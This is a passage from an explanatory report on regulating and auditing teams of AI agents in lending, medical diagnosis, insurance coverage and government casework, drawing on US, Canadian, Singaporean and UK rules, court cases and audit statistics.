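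The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use by the consequences of failure, how much agency they have given the system and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By these criteria, a team of agents that proposes loan refusals for a hurried officer to sign would probably rank as high risk, even if each agent's task is simple.

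The OCC's framework creates no enforceable expectations for banks. Nearly every item describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank preparing for an examination would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because it shows what the examiner may consider.

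State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Whether agents fall into a gap

Critics of the April guidance object that the agencies removed the old framework without saying what should govern AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that every existing function, from procurement to internal audit, now has to revise its assumptions. It also asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call, which many banks probably couldn't do.

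Commentators argue that AI agents remain subject to the rest of banking law even though the guidance leaves them out. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the agencies expect banks' existing governance practices to inform their controls for the excluded tools. Roval AI, a supplier with an interest in the subject, notes that the guidance preserves supervisors' power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same case to bankers, and Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use.

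A bank that wrongly refuses thousands of applicants cannot defend itself by pointing out that SR 26-2 does not mention agents, because its general legal duties still apply. But those duties mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and the phrase "unsafe or unsound" does not specify whether a bank must keep the full input of every handoff between agents. Two banks could read the same rules and keep very different records, and neither would know whether its records were adequate until an examiner or a court looked at a disputed case.

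No regulator seems to have published a finding against a bank over a decision made by a team of AI agents, so there is no precedent to settle the question.

### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Canada has taken the opposite approach from the US. Its banking supervisor's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, includes AI in its definition of a model. Federally supervised banks and insurers will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one and manage it from design to retirement. The rating depends partly on a model's autonomy and its effect on customers. As under the EU's AI Act, a bank with six agents would have to decide whether they count as one or six.

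In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Under the proposal, financial institutions should identify where they use AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring would depend on the rating. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

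The UK relies mainly on holding individual managers accountable. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager if it shows that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A British bank should therefore be able to answer American Banker's question about who is accountable, at least at senior level. The regime does not specify what to record, but it gives managers a strong personal reason to want good records, which may be the only proof of what they did.

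An auditor can use Canada's inventory to find out which version of which agent handled an application, and Britain's statement of responsibilities to find out which manager had to make sure that the agent worked. The US framework mentions both, but only as things a bank may have.

### Why single files hide systematic errors

All of these supervisors care about patterns across many decisions, which an auditor cannot see in one file. Suppose the document agent omits the second payslip of 5% of applicants who have two jobs. If 30% of applicants in one group of 10,000 have two jobs, and 10% do in another group of the same size, the agent will understate the income of about 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second. An auditor who examines any one of these files alone will see what looks like an isolated error.

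The simplest fair-lending test compares approval rates between groups. If a bank approves 54% of applicants in one group and 72% in another, the ratio is 0.75. Many analysts investigate ratios below 0.8, a threshold borrowed from employment law. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race for loans other than mortgages, so analysts often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

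A gap in approval rates may have legitimate causes, such as higher debts in one group, so analysts also compare applicants with similar finances. With a team of agents, this step can hide the error it is supposed to find. An analyst who takes incomes from the bank's records will compare the applicant in the example with people who really earn $4,500, and the refusal will look justified. The analyst has to recalculate at least a sample of the incomes from the original documents.

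The bank can also run each application through the team twice, changing only the applicant's name. Suppose it does this for 1,000 applications and the two outcomes differ for 40 of them. If the name made no difference, those 40 should split about evenly between the two names. If 31 of them went against the applicant with the name typical of one group, chance would be a poor explanation, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests.

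The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits treating applicants differently because of race or sex. The agent that dropped second payslips, however, treats everyone with two jobs alike, and since July 2026 Regulation B no longer prohibits such a practice merely because it harms one group more. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon tests for unequal effects, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for them. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a lawsuit in Washington seeks to overturn the Regulation B change, although the CBM's *Regulatory Dispatch* (2026) notes that banks that relied on it in good faith may be protected even if the suit succeeds.

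Regulation B also forbids lenders to exclude income because it comes from part-time work. If most of the dropped payslips came from part-time jobs, the bank could be in breach of that provision, whichever groups the applicants belonged to.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that the company had failed to test its automated lending models for unfair effects, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of refusal or worse terms. The case concerned conventional models rather than AI agents.

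### How much a clean sample proves

To estimate how often the team makes a mistake of any kind, an auditor can draw files at random and recheck each one from the original papers. Suppose the auditor checks 300 files and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

```
0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049
```

This is just under 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean files is a quick way to get the same answer. But a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. One error among the 300 files would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

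| Files checked, all without errors | Upper limit for the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% limit applies to all applicants together. If only 30 of the 300 files came from people with two jobs, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 9.5%. An auditor who suspects a problem in one group should draw extra files from it.

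The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only four errors in five, the lowest limit the sample can support is about 1.25%. The sample should also include approvals, since an agent that leaves out payslips may also leave out debts.

### When the team changes between samples

A sample measures the team that made the sampled decisions, and that team may have changed since. Suppose the bank replaced the document agent's model near the end of the quarter, and only 20 of the 300 sampled files came from the new version. The auditor knows that the old version's error rate was probably about 1% or less, which is of little use now. For the new version, the auditor knows only that the rate is probably 13.9% or less.

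Conventional credit models usually change on a schedule that the bank controls. A team of agents may change whenever an engineer edits an instruction, adds a tool or switches to a cheaper model, and the supplier of a hosted model can alter it without the bank noticing. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, the scope and frequency of a bank's checks may depend on how fast a system changes and how much it relies on models that outsiders continuously update.

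After every change to the system, the bank can rerun a set of past applications whose incomes have already been checked by hand. If the new version gets 300 of them right, the bank has some evidence that it works before it affects any real applicants. That evidence weakens with use because engineers will tend to adjust the agents until they pass those particular files, so the bank should regularly replace some of them. Past applications also can't test how the agents handle a new type of payslip.

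To detect changes it does not know about, the bank needs to check a steady sample of new decisions. If it checks 30 a day and the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, it will learn little from one day's results, because about 40% of days would still show no errors. Over two weeks, the bank would expect to find about 13 errors instead of 4, which is enough to prompt an investigation. By then, a team handling 1,000 applications a day would have made about 280 more mistakes than at the old rate.

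## What medical and health insurance rules require

In medicine, the US rules for a team of agents depend on how its output is used. People could use the same analysis of a patient's file to advise a doctor, as part of a medical device, or to help an insurer decide whether to pay.

| Use | Example | What the law mainly asks |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a clinician | A list of possible diagnoses | Can the clinician check the basis of the advice? |
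| Medical device | Software that measures a tumour on a scan | Is the device safe and effective, and does it stay so when it changes? |
| Payment decision | An insurer's refusal to cover a nursing-home stay | Did a qualified person consider this particular patient? |

### Advice that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software. A 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and treatment guidelines, and it must support the professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they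 don't rely mainly on the software.

To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs and how they built and validated it. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation and point out any missing or unexpected data. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways.

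Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from their records could therefore be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours would be a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The law firm also lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several methods a developer might have to describe.

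### What "basis" means after a debate

The guidance does not address software in which several agents discuss a patient before one of them writes a recommendation. The basis for that recommendation could be the whole discussion, a summary of it or the facts each agent relied on.

A doctor can't check the agents' summary by reading only the summary. Their full discussion is too long to be useful, because a doctor with ten minutes for a patient won't read 30 pages of messages, and the FDA warns against information overload. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out what led to their conclusions.

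The most useful basis is probably a short list of the patient facts that support the recommendation, along with any disagreement the agents left unresolved. Under the guidance, developers should not omit material information from the inputs and should show what is known and unknown about the patient, which gives this reading some support. An unresolved disagreement about a laboratory result seems to be one such unknown, and a doctor can check the result in seconds.

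The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so one bad summary would not turn exempt software into a medical device. A team of agents designed to hide every disagreement might well fail the criterion.

### How medical teams fail together

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which drew wide attention to medical teams of AI agents in 2025, has a language model act as a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the others' conclusions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested it on difficult published cases. It had to ask questions and order tests one step at a time, and each test had a price. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. The panel reached 79.9% at $2,397, or 85.5% at $7,184. Across models from several suppliers, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

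The panel was also about four times as accurate as experienced doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or the internet. All the models in that study are now old, and a panel may add less to a stronger model.

Later work was less favourable to teams. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared six team designs with single models on six sets of medical questions, some of which included images. The teams did better in some of the 24 combinations of model and question set, but many scored lower where the single model was already strong.

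The researchers then examined how the teams reached their answers, using 720 logs to identify ten ways in which agents fail together. They used a language model, which they call MedAgentAudit's auditor, to check for these failures in 14,400 cases while the teams worked.

| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent with a specialist role gives no specialist reasoning | 42.7% |
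| The team follows an agent's title instead of the evidence | 28.8% |
| The team changes its answer between rounds although the facts are the same | 18.5% |
| An agent states something that the patient's text or image does not support | 16.6% |
| Agents give the same answer for incompatible reasons | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |

The last figure understates the danger to a correct minority because it is a share of all cases, including those in which every agent agreed or the majority was right. In the first round, a wrong majority prevailed over a correct minority in fewer than 4% of the steps at which the team combined its views or decided. In the second and third rounds, this happened in 17% to 19% of those steps. In one case, a radiology agent correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the summary kept two other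 agents' view that the spaces were normal.

Deferring to the specialist is not a safe alternative. In another case, the summarising agent sided with the agent labelled as a radiologist against two others, giving only its title as the reason and without checking the scan. This kind of deference appeared in 35% of the summaries in the first round and 69% in the third.

Medical experts checked 200 instances that the auditor had flagged and 200 that it had not. They rejected 48 of the flags, about a quarter, and found six failures the auditor had missed. The shares in the table are therefore rough, particularly for the rare failures. The questions also came from benchmarks, where nobody can order another test or talk to the patient.

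### A correct opinion that the summary left out

In this invented example, five agents discuss a patient with high blood pressure and a potassium level of 3.1, where below about 3.5 is low. The patient takes a diuretic, a drug that often lowers potassium, and four of the agents attribute the low potassium to it. The hormone agent finds that the potassium was already low on 3 March, before the patient's first prescription on 20 March. It flags possible primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure, and recommends a blood test for it.

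The hormone agent is right, but the general medicine agent, which writes the summary, reports only that the panel attributes the low potassium to the diuretic. The doctor switches the patient to another drug, and a different clinic finds the disorder two years later.

An auditor could reconstruct what happened from the following fields.

| Recorded field | Entry | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
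| Each agent's answer before the discussion | Hormone agent: aldosteronism; the other four: the diuretic | One agent had the correct diagnosis |
| Each agent's answer after every round | No agent changed its answer | The hormone agent did not withdraw its view |
| Sources relied on | Hormone agent: the result of 3 March and the prescription of 20 March; the others: only the latest result | The other agents never dealt with the decisive fact |
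| The summarising agent's full input | All five answers | The hormone agent's view arrived |
| The summarising agent's output | Only the diuretic | The view disappeared in the summary |
| The doctor's screen | The summary, with no link to the separate answers | The doctor could not see the disagreement |

A hospital's usual records would not reveal any of this. The patient's chart would contain the laboratory results, the prescriptions, the summary and the doctor's note. A careful auditor could conclude from the two dates in the chart that the diuretic had not caused the low potassium. But the auditor would think all five agents had missed this. The hospital might then buy a better medical model when it needed to change how the team writes summaries.

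Even with the full record, the auditor can't be sure that the omission changed the patient's treatment, because replaying the agents' steps doesn't show what the doctor would have done with a different summary. To test this, the hospital could give one group of other doctors a summary that includes the hormone agent's view and another group a summary that leaves it out, then count how many in each group order the blood test.

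Doctors should not see every minority opinion, because they might soon start skipping them. If lone agents disagreed in 200 of 1,000 cases and were right in 20, doctors would have to consider ten opinions, on average, to find one correct diagnosis. The hospital could give priority to opinions that, like the hormone agent's, cite a fact in the patient's record that the majority did not address. An auditor can also compare the agents' separate answers with the summary in every case and count the omissions, without knowing the correct diagnoses.

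### Why an access log does not show who decided

In the US, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle their patient data to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information. The rule also requires them to give each user a unique name or number.

These duties exist mainly to protect privacy, for instance by revealing that an employee looked up a neighbour's test results. For the patient with low potassium, the access log might contain these entries.

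| Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | svc-diagnosis | Viewed laboratory results |
| 09:14:03 | svc-diagnosis | Viewed laboratory results |
| 09:14:05 | svc-diagnosis | Viewed prescriptions |
| 09:16:40 | svc-diagnosis | Created a note |
| 09:31:10 | The doctor's own account | Viewed the note |
| 09:32:25 | The doctor's own account | Changed a prescription |

All five agents use the same service account, "svc-diagnosis", which is a login for software rather than a person. So the log doesn't show which agent compared the results with the prescriptions, which one wrote the note, or who asked for the analysis. The doctor is the most visible person in the log but knew the least about the disagreement.

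The HIPAA rule requiring a separate identity for each user dates from long before teams of AI agents, so it is unclear whether each agent counts as a user. A hospital should still give each agent its own identity and record the person or department it is working for. The access log would then show which agent opened each document, but not which agent made a decision. The hormone agent and the pharmacy agent might open the same two documents and reach opposite conclusions, yet their log entries would look alike.

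HIPAA also requires organisations to keep certain documents, including security policies and the written records required by the Security Rule, for six years from when they were created or last in effect. The rule does not clearly require every log entry to be kept that long, but many organisations keep their logs for six years to be safe. State laws determine how long hospitals keep medical records, but a hospital might not count messages between agents as part of the medical record. It should decide this before it starts using a team of agents, because otherwise the software supplier may delete the messages after a few weeks.

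### Replacing one agent in a medical device

A team of AI agents that reads scans is a medical device, and its manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. For most devices, the manufacturer must apply again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer decides that a change doesn't meet this threshold, it must document why.

To make this judgement, the manufacturer has to test the whole team after every replacement, not just the new agent. Suppose one agent measures nodules on lung scans and another recommends when to scan again. The manufacturer replaces the measuring agent with one that finds 94% of nodules instead of 93%. The new agent also tends to add "probably harmless" to its measurements, which leads the other agent to recommend fewer follow-up scans. The team may now find cancers later, even though the new agent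 is better at its own task.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the lung scans, a plan might allow a new version of the measuring agent if the team as a whole finds at least as many cancers as before on a fixed set of scans and recommends follow-up at least as reliably. The FDA expects planned changes to be specific, so a plan that allowed any future model would probably be too broad.

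Hosted models fit poorly into this system because a supplier can update the model without notice, which changes the device without the manufacturer having tested it. The manufacturer should require a fixed version in its contract or run the model itself.

The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to keep records of design changes and the tests that support them. Software devices also carry an identifier that includes a version number, but one number covers the whole product. An auditor needs a list that links this number to the exact model and instructions of every agent, and the hospital has to note in the patient's record which version it used. Without both records, the auditor can't find the other patients whose scans the same agent measured.

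Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report to the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

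These duties begin only when somebody has reason to suspect the device. If a team of agents that reads scans leaves a correct minority opinion out of its summary, the doctor sees what looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis and may never report it. The duties also don't cover software that is exempt because it only advises clinicians, so the supplier of the five agents in the potassium case would not have to tell the FDA even if it learned of the omission.

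### When an insurer refuses to pay

The clearest US rules on automated refusals to pay for treatment apply to Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans in place of the government's Medicare programme. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees both. The FDA's rules do not determine whether an insurer has to pay for treatment.

In February 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they may use AI to help decide on coverage, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm would break the rules if it relied on a larger data set instead of the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations or clinical notes, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Software may predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but a plan can't end coverage just because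 the predicted time is up, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *CMS clarifies Medicare Advantage organizations’ use of AI and algorithms*. The plan has to assess the patient's condition first.

Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, a physician or other suitable health professional must review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the plan issues it. RACmonitor's *The Crux of Criteria* adds that the reviewer needs expertise "appropriate for the service at issue". Other insurers come under different rules, many of them state laws. California, for example, has since 2025 required a licensed doctor or other competent professional to decide whether care is medically necessary.

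An auditor can test whether a team of agents took account of the individual patient. For example, a team might refuse further nursing-home care for a patient whose notes say that they cannot climb stairs and live alone on the third floor. The auditor can rerun the case with notes describing a patient who walks well and lives with family, and again with notes describing a patient in much worse condition. If the team recommends the same number of days every time, it is probably relying on an average for the diagnosis. The auditor also needs evidence that the clinician who reviewed the refusal had the right expertise and opened the notes before it went out. A name and signature are not enough, since a clinician may simply accept what the software proposes.

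### Medicare's trial of AI

In January 2026, CMS began a trial called WISeR in the government-run part of Medicare. It covers six states and a limited list of services, such as steroid injections for back pain and some nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for prior authorisation, the insurer's agreement before treatment that it will probably pay. If they don't ask, they face a review before Medicare pays the bill. Private companies use AI to help conduct the reviews.

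Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software alone may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS can audit the decisions of the companies that review requests, and HIPAA's Security Rule binds those companies directly.

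The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves. CMS counts the refused requests that never led to a paid claim, multiplies them by the average payment for the service and subtracts the share that Medicare would have refused anyway. In an invented calculation with 80 such requests, an average payment of $5,000 and a previous refusal rate of 3%, the savings would be:

```
80 × $5,000 × (1 − 0.03) = $388,000
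```

The company would get a percentage of this sum. It loses its payment for a refusal that the doctor successfully appeals, and CMS lowers its pay if its decisions are slow or inaccurate. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make up for it with about 11% more refusals that nobody overturned (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11). CMS can also withhold payments or end a contract, which is a stronger deterrent if CMS discovers the problem.

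Cohen wrote for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the trial's records. One request in the records went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says companies should respond within three. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate alone does not prove the refusals were wrong. The outcomes of resubmissions and appeals would be better evidence.

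EFF found that another company, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. An auditor who saw only the word "affirmed" in the company's records might assume that someone or something had assessed the patient.

Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. CMS told Virtix that providers had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters, and told Zyter that no decision letters had gone out. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS noticed failures within weeks, but not how individual patients fared. Little is publicly known about the companies' AI systems, including whether any uses a team of agents.

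The WISeR trial may end early, because Congress could stop it through the next government funding law. The current one expires on 11 December 2026.

### Lawsuits over automated refusals

The leading US case over automated refusals concerns nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. The court has to determine whether software or doctors made the decision, a question that would also arise if the insurer had used a team of AI agents instead.

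The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care. The subsidiary's 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by its program, nH Predict. Potter reports that staff risked discipline for missing this target. If so, a doctor's signature would be weak evidence of an independent decision. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

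The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals. This figure probably overstates the program's error rate, although many people have repeated it as that rate, because only about 0.2% of patients appealed and they probably had the strongest cases. Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are more informative. In 2023, the plans refused 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so the plans reversed nearly 10% of all refusals (0.12 × 0.80 = 0.096). Some reversals may have resulted from new documents rather than errors, and many patients with a good case never appealed. An insurer could estimate its error rate much better by having independent doctors recheck a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

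The surviving claims rest mainly on UnitedHealth's promise to its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over evidence, including documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, the records of the company's AI review board, and performance evaluations of the staff who recommended how much care patients should get. The company does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules.

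This list is useful to auditors of agent teams because even a complete record of the agents' messages would not contain the staff's targets or training, which may explain why people accepted what the software proposed. Insurers should keep documents on both with the audit record.

Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. Cigna faces another over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one claim per second. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth has to produce some documents dating from January 2017, which an insurer that had deleted everything after HIPAA's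 six-year retention period could not have supplied.

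## What public bodies must be able to show

A public body may decide only what a law empowers it to decide, whereas a bank may refuse a loan for any reason the law does not forbid. People also can't take their business elsewhere when a public body decides against them. Public law therefore requires public bodies to produce evidence that banks rarely have to produce. The details differ between countries, but five duties are common.

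| Duty | What a team of agents has to leave behind |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | The law that allows the decision, and the identity of the official who holds the power to make it |
| Reasons | The facts and rules behind the decision, written down when the agency made it |
| Hearing | The notice to the person, their full reply, and proof that the reply reached whoever decided |
| Appeal | The original documents, so that a tribunal can look at the facts afresh |
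| Access to records | The agents' messages, stored so that staff can find them by case |

### Who exercised a discretion

Many laws give officials a choice. Suppose a law says that an official "may" cancel a debt for overpaid benefits if repayment would cause hardship. A team of agents reads a claimant's bank statements, compares her case with the agency's guidance and proposes that she repay, and an official clicks "agree".

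When an official relies on software, it can be debatable whether the official decided anything. The Federal Court of Australia faced this problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which involved no AI. An official had entered some details into a template, and software produced a letter telling a taxpayer that he could settle his debt with a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded interest as well. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The taxpayer therefore could not rely on it. The third judge thought this requirement was unsuited to automated government.

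Courts elsewhere may reason differently, and a legislature can authorise software to decide. But if the law gives the choice to an official, the agency needs evidence that the official made it. A signature added after 12 seconds, as in the loan case, is weak evidence. A better record would include the documents the official opened, the options shown on the screen and a sentence the official wrote about hardship in their own words.

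A team of agents can also apply a rigid rule where the law gives a public body discretion, which courts in common-law countries generally don't allow. Suppose an engineer wrote in one agent's instructions that nobody with savings above $2,000 suffers hardship. A claimant with $2,100 and a large medical bill would not get the individual judgement she is legally entitled to, and the official might not know that the limit exists. An auditor can find the limit if the agency kept the instructions in force that day. Otherwise, the auditor can replay the case with savings of $1,900 and $2,100, using medical bills of different sizes, and see whether the proposal changes with the savings regardless of the bill.

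### Reasons, replies and records

After a complaint, a bank can replay a refusal and write a better explanation, but a US federal agency has less freedom in court. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by reasons its lawyers found later. The agency may withdraw a decision after replaying it, but it can't use the replay to supply a new justification. It therefore needs reliable reasons when it makes the decision, and an AI agent's own account may not provide them.

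In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that an agency must give welfare recipients notice and a chance to respond before it stops their payments. Using a team of AI agents adds a new way for the deciding official to miss part of that response. If an agent summarizes a 12-page reply and leaves out the page that matters, the recipient has had a formal chance to respond, but the official decides without knowing what that page said. The agency should keep the full reply with the summary so that an auditor can compare them.

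On appeal, the original documents usually matter more than the agents' messages, because many tribunals decide the facts again. The tribunal's own systems must also be reliable. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a software bug at the courts service for England and Wales that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

Freedom of information laws generally cover only existing records, so a request can't obtain a comparison that the software never recorded. US agencies may destroy federal records only under schedules that the National Archives approves. If the agents' messages count as federal records, an agency that lets its supplier delete them after 30 days could be breaking the law. An agency might also try to withhold the messages under an exemption that protects officials' frank internal advice, but it is unclear whether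 that exemption covers a discussion between agents.

### Agents in casework

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already uses machine learning to flag tax returns that may involve fraud or identity theft. It is now testing AI agents to help staff process potential fraud cases. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), the tool is meant to read and summarise the taxpayer's reply, build a case and hand it to an employee for a decision. An IRS director called this work "rote" and said that people would always make the judgements. He gave no date for wider use.

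The word "rote" undersells the task. Deciding which of a taxpayer's pages belong in a summary takes judgement.

In September 2026, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS did not consistently track data-quality checks on its high-impact AI models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The finding isn't specifically about agents, but an agency that can't reliably show how it checked one model's data will find it harder to do so for a team of agents that pass data to one another.

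The US Department of Veterans Affairs has said that AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims. In *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reports that a member of Congress had heard from some employees that the claims technology produced incorrect information. This account is second-hand and includes no error rate, but an audit could measure one.

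The Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" would give agents minimal privileges and let them work alone only on closely monitored networks, Will reported. These controls limit the damage an agent can do to the department's systems, but they produce no evidence that a decision about a farmer's payment was right.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, set the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Nothing seems to have replaced it, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) still refers agencies to its requirements.

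The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to critical government services. AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Since April 2026, agencies have had to document that they follow seven minimum practices for it:

1. Test the AI before using it.
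2. Assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.
3. Monitor it for changes and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The agency has to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it.

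The "principal basis" test is hard to apply to a team. Under the memorandum, AI can be part of the process for making an important decision without being a principal basis for it. The memorandum also applies to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. An agency could assess six agents separately and conclude that none was a principal basis, even though the official had no other information. It makes more sense to assess the team's combined output.

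Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. The IRS tool could qualify, even though its summaries may affect real taxpayers.

The memorandum calls for traceability only "where possible", as part of monitoring, and does not require a record of each decision. It states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant generally can't sue an agency merely for ignoring it. Claimants have to rely on older law, such as the right to a hearing.

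### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This includes a system that contributes to only one decision in a series, or that produces a summary an officer uses to determine eligibility. A department would therefore not avoid the directive by splitting the work among several agents. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients.

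A tool like the one the IRS is testing would fall under the directive in most Canadian departments, but not at the Canada Revenue Agency, because the law that set up the agency excludes it.

Departments do not have to apply the directive to systems that only do clerical work, such as checking that a form is complete, or that follow rules in legislation without replacing judgement. An agent that checks for missing fields could be exempt on its own, but one that extracts income from payslips probably would not be.

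A Canadian government department must publish an assessment of a system's impact before using it. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The questions about protective measures cover audit trails, reasons for decisions and ways to challenge them. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for these measures, it deducts 15% from its risk points. It then divides its risk points by 169 to get a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels.

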